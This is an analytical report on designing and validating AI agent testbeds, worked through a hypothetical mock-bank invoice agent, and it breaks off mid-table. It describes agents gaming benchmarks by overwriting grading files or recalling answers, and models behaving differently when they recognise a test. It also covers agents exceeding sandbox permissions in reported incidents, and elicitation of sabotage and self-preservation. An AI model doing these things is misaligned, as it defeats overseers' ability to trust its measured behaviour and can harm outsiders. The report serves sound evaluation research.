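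Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced *Bloom* with results for four behaviours in 16 models. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists the behaviours as delusional sycophancy, instructed sabotage over a long task, self-preservation and a model's bias in favour of itself.

Generated scenarios are of little use if the judge scores them inaccurately. Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's scores with human labels and found a strong correlation. They also checked that Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave. Both checks are worth repeating for each new behaviour, since a judge that detects flattery may still miss fraud.

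Researchers also need to check that the seeds cover the behaviour they are studying. In AuditBench, giving the auditor Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. The auditor found models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the mixed result partly to Petri's default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Researchers studying other behaviours should write their own seeds.

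Some generated scenarios will be broken. An invoice might show one total at the top and another at the bottom, leaving no correct amount to pay. A program can catch faulty sums, but a person should still read a sample. If one model writes the invoices, plays the supplier and scores the agent, the same error can affect all three jobs, with no disagreement to reveal it. Researchers who compare two agents should save the scenarios so that both agents get the same ones.

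### Scoring the result

The simplest way to score an agent is to check the results of its work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, then compared the company's database with the state it should have reached. The benchmark also checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price (*Counsel*, 2026). This kind of scoring is inexpensive and gives the same answer every time.

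Scoring only the outcome can miss serious misconduct. Suppose an agent that handles invoices pays the right supplier the right amount, but first emails the supplier's bank details to a stranger. The ledger would still be correct. Qi and colleagues recommend also measuring the process, including how often the agent breaks a rule and whether its record is complete. A person or a language model can judge the transcript, although a language model may misread it or follow an instruction hidden in it.

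Zhu and colleagues advise researchers to pilot any such judge and measure its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. A scoring program should accept every final state that counts as success and check the parts that should not have changed. For the invoice agent, this means checking the outgoing mail and supplier records as well as the ledger, which would catch the leaked bank details. Researchers can then use the judge mainly for matters that no database records, such as whether the agent gave the clerk an honest explanation.

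Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in how they recognised success and seven had flaws in their tasks. In τ-bench's airline tests, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers had asked for things that the rules forbade, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result was an unchanged database. The problem was milder in the shop tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing passed five of the 115 shop tasks.

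The same mistake is possible with the invoice agent. Suppose the researchers count a decision as correct when the agent pays an honest invoice or leaves a fraudulent one unpaid. The table compares three agents on two sets of 100 invoices. In the last column, each fraudulent invoice is paired with an honest one that differs only in the sign of fraud, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

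| Agent | Score with 20 frauds in 100 | Score with 60 frauds in 100 | Score on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Pays every invoice | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Pays 95% of honest invoices and stops 75% of frauds | 91% | 83% | About 71%, if its errors are independent |

Researchers who study fraud have good reason to include many fraudulent cases, but under the simple score this rewards an agent that does nothing. Such an agent would score 100 per cent if they reported only the share of frauds stopped. Matched pairs remove this advantage. One of AgentDojo's measures has a similar effect because it gives credit only if the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no harmful side effects.

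When an agent should refuse to pay, the researchers can require it to hold the invoice and tell the clerk why, so that an idle agent doesn't pass. They should also publish the results for honest and fraudulent invoices separately, because a bank may think one missed fraud is worse than many late payments. Running an idle agent and an agent that pays every invoice before the real test costs almost nothing and would expose most scoring mistakes of this kind.

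A single run is weak evidence of reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent has probability p of succeeding at a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding every time is p to the power k. For example, an agent that gets an invoice right 95 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of doing so eight times in a row.

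The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. One agent might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50 per cent, but when they must succeed on all eight attempts at a task, the first scores 50 per cent and the second 0.4 per cent. The first agent is much more useful to a bank that can find out which invoices the agent handles correctly. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks and scored below 25 per cent over eight attempts at the shop tasks.

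Repeated attempts, by contrast, help a fraudster, who needs to succeed only once. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The software that connects a model to its tools also has to stay the same for every model compared. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* points out that τ-bench comes with four versions of this software. One ends the run if the agent makes a formatting mistake in a tool call, and another lets it continue. Two models tested with different versions might score differently for this reason alone.

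Finally, a score needs a point of comparison. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has an AI system build a customer-service agent from a business's records, then tests that agent on simulated customers. An expert-written reference agent scores 82.2 per cent, so a system that reached 80 per cent would be close to expert work. Xu and colleagues had no money to test people in their simulated office, which makes the 30.3 per cent harder to interpret. For the invoice agent, the natural comparison is with the clerks who check invoices now. Stopping 75 per cent of frauds would be an improvement if the clerks stop 60 per cent, but a danger if they stop 95 per cent.

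### Scale and fidelity in a multi-agent testbed

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call concerns groups of agents that act for different people or organisations. The foundation wants researchers to study these groups over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, economic limits and ways to communicate. The table shows how the five properties it requests would apply to a market where companies' invoice agents deal with suppliers' agents.

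| Property | What the foundation wants | In the invoice market |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable | A realistic number of agents, with varied tools and knowledge | Hundreds of firms that use different accounting software |
| High-fidelity | The behaviour of frontier agents, without crude simplification | The models that firms actually use, working through long tasks |
| Externally valid | A reasoned account of when results should hold in deployment | Comparisons with records from real invoice systems |
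| Safe and secure | Study of dangerous group behaviour without uncontrolled release | No real accounts, and no messages to outsiders |
| Reproducible | Fair comparison of different methods | Saved model versions, invoices and market rules |

The first two properties conflict because frontier models are expensive to run in large numbers. In TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $4.20 per task. At that price, a market of 400 agents each doing one such task would cost $1,680. Testing ten sets of market rules five times each would cost $84,000. If a smaller model could do the work for a fiftieth of the price, the whole experiment would cost as much as one run with the larger model. These figures are illustrative because prices change and a purchase may take less work than an office task.

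The foundation suggests research on this substitution, using small models trained to imitate frontier agents. Magentic Marketplace shows why the imitation would have to be close. Extra search results barely affected GPT-4o but cut Claude Sonnet 4's score by almost two-thirds, so neither of these leading models could have replaced the other on that question. Qwen3-14b, a much smaller model, sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much, so a market full of such agents would mostly reveal the small model's weaknesses.

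Researchers could run a market of 20 agents with both the small model and the frontier model, check that the results agree, and then use the small model for the market of 400. But some of the behaviour they want to study, such as a price collapse that spreads from firm to firm, may appear only in the large market, so the 20-agent comparison can't show whether the small model reproduces it accurately. They would still need a few full-size runs with the frontier model, preferably under the market rules that lead to the most trouble in the small-model runs.

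## What a sandbox result can and cannot show

Suppose the invoice agent handles 94 per cent of invoices correctly in the mock bank. Before relying on that figure, the bank needs to know whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, whether repeating it would give the same result, whether it separates good agents from bad ones, and whether the result would hold with real customers. A test that fails on any one of these can mislead the bank, even if it does well on the other three.

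### Validity, reliability, discrimination and transfer

A test has *validity* if it measures what it claims to measure. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, required this in an early 2025 call for AI evaluations, asking that high scores go with high performance in the real domain and low scores with poor performance. Zhu and colleagues divide validity into two conditions. An agent should complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and the scoring should record a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The idle agent that passed τ-bench's airline tasks violated the first condition. A ledger check violates the second if it misses an email leaking a supplier's bank details.

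A test has *reliability* if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Chance variation in the model can reduce reliability, and so can changes in the test setup. OSWorld, a test of agents on ordinary computer software, relied on live websites for some of its tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had broken because the sites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate there by 28 percentage points. A reliable test can still lack validity, since a faulty scoring program can give the same wrong score every time.

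*Discrimination* is a test's power to separate better systems from worse ones. If two versions of the invoice agent score 90 and 93 per cent, each on a different set of 200 invoices, the standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points, so two equally good agents would differ by at least this much roughly three times in ten. Giving both agents the same invoices usually helps, because researchers can then focus on the ones where the agents' results differ. If both score 99 per cent, the invoices are too easy and the test will not be useful for much longer.

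Transfer is the hardest of the four to establish from inside a sandbox. Singh and colleagues stress the difference between transfer and reproducibility, because an experiment can repeat perfectly and still not correspond to real use. Direct evidence of transfer requires a comparison with reality, such as paired simulated and real trials. A comparison between agents may also transfer when their scores don't. For example, the mock bank might correctly show that one agent is better than another, although both make twice as many mistakes with real invoices.

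### Fifteen kinds of evidence

Singh and colleagues break these four questions down into fifteen dimensions. These were written mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial equipment, so some need adapting for an agent that only handles software. The questions in the table apply the dimensions to the mock bank.

| Dimension | A reviewer's question about the mock bank |
|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Do the invoices, emails and suppliers resemble real ones? |
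| Controllability | Can researchers vary the frauds, amounts and delays as they wish? |
| Observability | Do the logs hold everything needed to explain a wrong payment? |
| Containment | What evidence is there that payments and messages can't get out? |
| Reproducibility | Could another team rerun the test with the same versions and files? |
| Scenario portability | Would the same case work the same way in another group's mock bank? |
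| Timing fidelity | Do payment confirmations take as long as they do in real banking? |
| Network realism | Do connections slow down, fail and refuse access as the bank's do? |
| Actuator and plant realism | Do machines respond as real ones would? (This doesn't apply to the invoice agent.) |
| Integration of production hardware or software | Does the test include the bank's own payment software? |
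| Evidence of transfer from simulation | Has anyone compared the results with real accounts departments? |
| Attack and fault injection | Are the attacks as good as a determined fraudster's? |
| Scalability | Can the team afford enough runs to support the claim? |
| Openness and auditability | Can outsiders inspect the code, invoices and logs? |
| Governance records | Who approved the test, and how did they handle exceptions? |

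A reviewer grades each dimension as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. Strong evidence means documented measurements and records that someone else can check. Moderate evidence makes the capability plausible but leaves some of the validation undone, and weak evidence is partial or relies on a crude stand-in. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because they think numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence usually has.

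The grades depend on the claim. The mock bank's logs might be strong evidence of which invoices the agent paid but weak evidence of why. Singh and colleagues graded families of sandbox against claims about real deployment and rated none of them strong on world fidelity, machine realism or evidence of transfer. These grades are their own judgements from the literature, so other reviewers might grade some families differently.

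To combine the grades, Singh and colleagues take the lowest one that matters:

L(D) = min e(d), over every dimension d in Rel(D).

Here D is the claim, e(d) is the grade for a dimension, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the argument. For this purpose, "unclear" counts as "absent". L(D) is the highest grade the claim may receive.

This rule explains why they found no support for the claim that an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox can safely use real accounts. Observability and reproducibility are strong if the researchers fixed the versions and saved complete records, but the evidence on attacks and on transfer of consequences is weak if they left out hidden instructions and irreversible actions. The claim is unsupported because there is no evidence on containment, since nothing shows that permission checks would contain an agent with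 a real account.

The first row of the next table gives the grades from that example. The other rows are illustrative and show how the result would change as researchers added evidence.

| Evidence available | Observability and reproducibility | Containment of real accounts | Attack tests | Transfer | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original tests | Strong | Absent | Weak | Weak | Absent |
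| Ten times as many runs | Strong | Absent | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| A thorough test of the permission checks | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Realistic attacks as well | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| A good comparison with supervised real accounts as well | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The researchers could instead claim only that the agent completes the tasks with the sandbox's own tools. This claim does not cover real accounts, so the missing containment evidence no longer weakens it.

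### Is the weakest grade the right summary?

The rule suits arguments in which every part is necessary. If nobody knows whether the agent can exceed its permissions, a million successful runs in a mock bank don't make it safe to connect the agent to a real one. Averaging would let a well-funded team make up for the missing evidence by collecting more of the kind it already had.

However, the minimum can overstate the support for a claim that needs many things to be true at once. If a claim needs five independent supports, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the minimum is 90 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not give a probability of safety and that even a full set of strong grades may be insufficient.

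The overall grade is also a crude guide to progress. In the table, realistic attack tests would teach researchers a great deal, but the overall grade stays at weak because evidence of transfer is still weak. A funder looking only at that grade might refuse to pay for useful work. A testbed with one weakness could also receive the same grade as a testbed with six. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the separate grades and use the minimum only to limit what a reader may conclude.

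The result depends heavily on which dimensions count as necessary, and a developer who wants a better grade can argue that a dimension is irrelevant. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice, based on how the system could cause harm and on any applicable standards, but they accept that some choices are matters of judgement. Someone other than the applicant should probably make those choices.

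A separate safeguard can legitimately change the list. If the bank's own software blocks any payment above £500, the claim that no single payment will exceed £500 depends on whether the block works and whether the agent can get round it, not on the agent's judgement. Singh and colleagues warn that such a safeguard needs its own evidence, especially if it relies on the same information as the system it guards. For example, a check that compares account numbers with the supplier records adds little if the agent can edit those records.

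The lowest grade is a good basis for rejecting claims that a system is safe to deploy, but the separate grades are more useful for deciding which experiment to fund next.

### Testing the testbed with known cases

A grade for attack tests or observability is still an opinion about the testbed. Researchers can check part of it by testing systems they already know to be sound as well as systems with planted flaws. They need the sound systems to reveal false alarms, because a test that flags everything would also find every planted flaw.

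In a hypothetical test, the researchers prepare 100 versions of the invoice agent. They plant a flaw in 40, such as a tendency to approve any invoice from one supplier, and leave the other 60 without one. The people running the test don't know which versions have a planted flaw. They count suspicious payments and flag any agent that makes too many.

| Rule | Flawed agents flagged, of 40 | Sound agents flagged, of 60 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
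|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at five suspicious payments | 32 | 6 | 80% | 10% |
| Flag at two suspicious payments | 38 | 24 | 95% | 40% |
| Flag every agent | 40 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed agents that the test flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound agents that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A test with equal rates can't distinguish flawed agents from sound ones, however high its detection rate. The better threshold depends on what each kind of error would cost the bank.

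Neither rate gives the probability that a flagged agent is flawed, because that also depends on how common flaws are. If the bank tests 2,000 agents and 5 per cent have the flaw, a threshold of five payments flags 80 of the 100 flawed agents and 190 of the 1,900 sound ones, so only 30 per cent of the alarms are correct. With a threshold of two payments, the share falls to 11 per cent. Agents that pass are less likely to have the flaw than they were before the test, but some may still have it. At the five-payment threshold, 20 of the 1,730 agents that pass are flawed.

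Results from 100 known cases are also quite uncertain. By a standard calculation, 32 detections out of 40 are compatible with a true detection rate of about 65 to 90 per cent, and six false alarms out of 60 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5 to 20 per cent. The uncertainty is greater if the 40 flawed agents share only ten flaws, with four copies of each, since copies tend to pass or fail together. It's also hard to be sure that the other 60 agents are sound, because the researchers know only that they planted no flaws in them. They should read the records of each false alarm in case the test has found an accidental flaw.

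For tests of ability, Zhu and colleagues recommend a version of the same idea that takes less work, in which researchers run the idle agent alongside a solver that follows the known solution and should pass every task. They also recommend looking closely at odd results from pilot runs. If agents fail only the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, those may have a shortcut.

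CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In trial runs during its revision, agents kept succeeding at one attack that required them to make an application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server themselves over the test's internal network. Another check accepted an attack whenever a certain database command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run, which inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

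### Faults that auditors found in published tests

Careful preparation doesn't remove every fault, as two programming benchmarks show. SWE-bench gives a model a reported problem in open-source software and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI created a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 of the problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent, had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required specific details of the solution when other choices were also valid. One test looked for a function by a name that the problem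 description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16 per cent of the full set would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, because checking only problems that a model fails will mostly find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without writing a correct fix.

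OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A high score might therefore partly reflect memory, which would be a failure of validity. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

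OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed only those in depth. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public set). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

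Both figures would be too low if the filter missed faults in the other 445 tasks, but they could be too high if the reviewers were too quick to find fault in tasks they knew the filter had flagged. Mixing in some tasks that the filter had cleared would have helped measure both errors, just as a test of flawed agents needs to include sound ones.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score must come from broken tasks. On the engineers' count of broken tasks, it is at least 14.4 points. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that let incomplete work pass, and a model may have passed others by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

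Other people had found problems independently. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set in which 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's partly because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

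Zhu and colleagues looked at a wider range of tests, but their sample wasn't random either. They collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, then assessed ten popular ones that had open code and together covered every type of ability. Seven of the ten had faulty scoring, which is worrying because people rely on these benchmarks, but that isn't an estimate of the rate among agent benchmarks in general.

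In SWE-Lancer, another programming test, an agent could overwrite the files used to grade its work and score 100 per cent without solving anything. Singh and colleagues treat this kind of fault as a threat to the evidence. It gives people outside the sandbox false assurance, even though nothing escapes.

Some newer tests follow this advice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can improve published scientific models and uses the checklist from Zhu and colleagues. It keeps the final test data from the agent, has a separate agent calculate the score and checks each run for cheating, but it lacks a comparison with human researchers.

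A funder could avoid the selection problem by asking reviewers to audit a random sample of tasks, including ones that agents pass. If the reviewers found ten faulty tasks in a sample of 100, the share of faulty tasks in the whole set would probably be between 6 and 17 per cent.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Even a test with sound tasks and accurate scoring can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

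Counting such remarks is the simplest measure. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* puts the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 above 80 per cent in some tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Heidari and colleagues found far lower rates in six open models. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, collected three answers to each and had GPT-5.4 score the answers for awareness of being tested. Between 0.17 and 6.1 per cent of answers scored above zero.

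But the result depended heavily on the scoring scale. The judge first used a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. When Heidari and colleagues had the same answers scored again from 0 to 100, the share above zero for the trained versions of two Olmo models rose from about 3–6 per cent to 57–67 per cent. Published rates from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless the judges used the same instructions.

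Researchers can also use a *probe*, a simple calculation that reads a property from the model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues built one from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. Given one ordinary conversation and one prompt from the honesty test, the probe identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The probe's readings were almost unrelated to whether an answer mentioned testing, so a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

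*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes in Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified existing safety tests, which suggests that the tests already look artificial to the model. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) disputes this kind of evidence because its probes responded mainly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the pairs used to build their probe, but their test prompts still differed from the ordinary conversations in topic, style and length.

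A planted behaviour is a more direct measure. Researchers train a model to do something harmless, such as adding particular labels to its code, only when it believes it is being tested. They can then count the labels even if the model never mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) extends the method beyond programming and trains the model not to write about its suspicions. This tests whether a detector can find awareness that researchers know is there, though awareness may look different in a model without this training.

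### What raises and lowers it

Larger models seem to be more aware that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Heidari and colleagues cite a later study of 37 open models that attributes the difference in awareness to instruction-following training rather than size.

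Training clearly affects how models distinguish tests from ordinary use. The Olmo models already distinguished the two internally before this kind of training, and the distinction became much clearer after it. Bharadwaj describes a comparison of two Olmo versions that differ only in the length of the last training stage, reinforcement learning. According to Heidari and colleagues, the longer training roughly doubled how often the model remarked on being tested.

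The design of the test also matters, and the builders of a sandbox have some control over it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task did more to prevent evaluation awareness than a realistic setting. It also reports that removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the model's awareness, even in capable models. For the mock bank, this suggests spending less on a convincing company website and more on invoices that a clerk might really receive. These results come from open models in staged workplace scenarios, so the builders would need to check them with the agent they are testing.

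### How much it changes behaviour

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. Heidari and colleagues cite similar evidence that awareness of testing made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. They also cite an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

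Other evidence points to smaller or less consistent effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) separates recognising a test from acting on that recognition. It cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two situations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that awareness of being tested could also make models comply more readily with harmful requests, apparently because nothing real was at stake. The same reasoning could make an agent reckless on a real network that it mistakes for an exercise, as in the incidents Anthropic reported in 2026.

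Part of the disagreement may come from treating evaluation awareness as one thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model that thinks someone is testing its ability from one that thinks someone is testing its limits. On a set of risky requests, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability than when it suspected a test of limits. It refused more often when it suspected either kind of test than when it suspected neither. These are correlations, and a dangerous request may both look like a safety test and give the model a reason to refuse.

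For a bank, the size of the error depends on how often the agent suspects a test and on how much the suspicion changes what it does. If suspicion is equally likely for easy and difficult invoices, then

real failure rate − measured failure rate = (a_test − a_use) × (f_unaware − f_aware),

where a_test and a_use are the shares of cases in which the agent suspects a test, in the sandbox and in real use, and the two f terms are its failure rates without and with that suspicion. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 60 per cent of sandbox cases and 10 per cent of real ones, and pays 2 per cent of fraudulent invoices when suspicious and 10 per cent otherwise. The sandbox would show a failure rate of 5.2 per cent, while the real rate would be 9.2 per cent.

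If suspicion didn't change the agent's payments, the error would be zero even if the agent recognised every test. If suspicion made the agent careless, the sandbox result would overstate the danger. The bank can't tell which of these applies by counting remarks about testing. The researchers would need to run the same invoices with stronger and weaker signs of a test and see whether the payments change.

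## What testbeds cost and how they are paid for

Repeated runs, planted flaws and realistic attacks make a result more trustworthy, but they make the testbed more expensive. Work after construction, such as repairs when a model's supplier changes its software, adds to the cost. A funder who compares proposals only by their building costs may choose a testbed that nobody can afford to use.

A better measure is the cost of one informative result over the testbed's whole life:

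cost per informative result = [B + H + L × (U + M + S + D)] / K

B is the cost of building the testbed. H is the cost of a human baseline, a test of how well people do the same tasks. L is the testbed's useful life in years, and U, M and S are the yearly costs of model usage, maintenance and security staff. D is the expected harm from a containment failure, which is the yearly chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would cause. K is the number of informative results, meaning those sound and precise enough to change what someone does, such as which payment agent a bank chooses.

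Counting runs instead of informative results can be badly misleading. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents. HAL had graded only 51 per cent of one general-purpose agent's attempts at τ-bench's airline tasks. τ-bench calculates a score only when a conversation formally ends, and this agent often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures, and about half the attempts it paid for produced no informative result.

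Liu used HAL's complete saved logs to grade the missing attempts without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks that used the airline's database, the agent's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 per cent, which closed its 13-point gap with an agent designed for the benchmark.

### Prices for building

The best published building prices are for the simulated software and tasks that AI companies buy to train their agents by trial and error. These products have much the same parts as a testbed. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who make or use them. They cite a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis of around $20,000 for a copy of a website. One interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each, though a very complex programming task can cost $20,000.

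The task prices are plausible for research testbeds too. Each task in TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, took about 17 hours of work to build, or roughly $1,000 at an assumed $60 an hour.

A funder might still pay more than these prices suggest. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive use of a product costs four to five times as much as use of one the supplier can also sell to others. Publishing a testbed's tasks would make them hard to resell, so a supplier might charge close to the exclusive price for a public testbed. The interviewees also gave no separate prices for containment or for checks with planted flaws.

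Building a testbed cheaply can waste more money than it saves. One researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to use. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one training run makes 64 attempts at a task, which costs $480 in computing, and that five such runs cost $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on building the task could waste the full $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to testbeds. If 30 agents each attempt a mock-bank task eight times at $4 per attempt, a broken task wastes $960.

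### Prices for running the tests

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by agents based on nine models across nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The average is about $1.84 per attempt, but the range is huge. The table gives some of the prices in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Test | One evaluation of one agent | Cost |
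|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | All the airline tasks | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | One pass through seven research engineering tasks | $140–$840 |
| MLE-Bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

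Some of these figures are probably too high. HAL's software counted certain model calls twice, and Liu found doubled costs in 44 of the 94 leaderboard entries that could be matched to logs. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The first three rows of the table come from HAL, so their upper ends may be inflated. HAL's $40,000 total may be too, but the true total would still be $20,000 even if the software had doubled every charge.

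*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calculated a similar total, $46,000 for 242 runs, from HAL's own cost data, so that total would contain the same double counting. Hugging Face nevertheless treats it as an independent reproduction of HAL's bill. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning to the leaderboard, but they had not recalculated the costs by 3 November 2026.

Higher spending doesn't guarantee a better score. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. Even if HAL had reported twice the true cost for the first agent only, that agent would still have cost more than four times as much as the second.

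Repeating tests makes them more expensive. Hugging Face estimates that running each of HAL's combinations eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers can cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while largely preserving the ranking of agents, by keeping only the tasks that agents have passed between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. However, this would be a poor way to search for rare misconduct, which may appear only in the dropped tasks.

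AISI explains that a fixed spending limit per attempt may also cause a test to understate what a model can do, because the longest tasks reach the limit first. An underfunded hacking test could therefore give false reassurance.

Future model bills are hard to predict. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Repeating last year's comparison should therefore become cheap. But finding the limits of the newest model may remain expensive, because many models perform better when researchers spend more on each run.

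### People, repairs and accidents

Human baselines can cost far more than a model's attempts. Redwood Research estimates that, on tasks leading models complete about half the time, the models cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would. RE-Bench's human baseline used 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost up to $56,800, compared with at most $840 for one pass by an agent. However, the baseline usually has to be paid for only once, unless the tasks change.

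A testbed needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several agents after OpenAI removed a setting from its interface, and found that some suppliers replace a model without changing its name. In October 2025 they planned to maintain and improve HAL for two years. By the following April, according to Hugging Face, the HAL team had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, and Liu notes that HAL's code repository was archived in July 2026. The maintainers still answered Liu's report within five weeks. Even so, a funder shouldn't assume that a maintenance plan will last without named staff and money for each year.

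None of these published costs includes the expected harm from a containment failure. The incidents of 2026 suggest how much it can vary. In Anthropic's first review, about one in 23,500 hacking runs involved a break-in, while in AISI's exercise with open internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. If each such run caused $100,000 of damage and clean-up, the expected harm would be about $4 per run at Anthropic's rate and $8,200 at AISI's.

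The $100,000 is only an assumption, and a mock bank with no route to the internet should have a much lower rate than either. Outsiders would suffer much of any damage, so it may not appear in the builder's accounts, but the funder should still include it.

### A mock bank over two years

The table combines these costs for a well-made mock bank that stays useful for two years. The software price is the one quoted for a complex product, and the price per task is in the middle of the published range. The other figures are assumptions.

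| Cost | How it arises | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|
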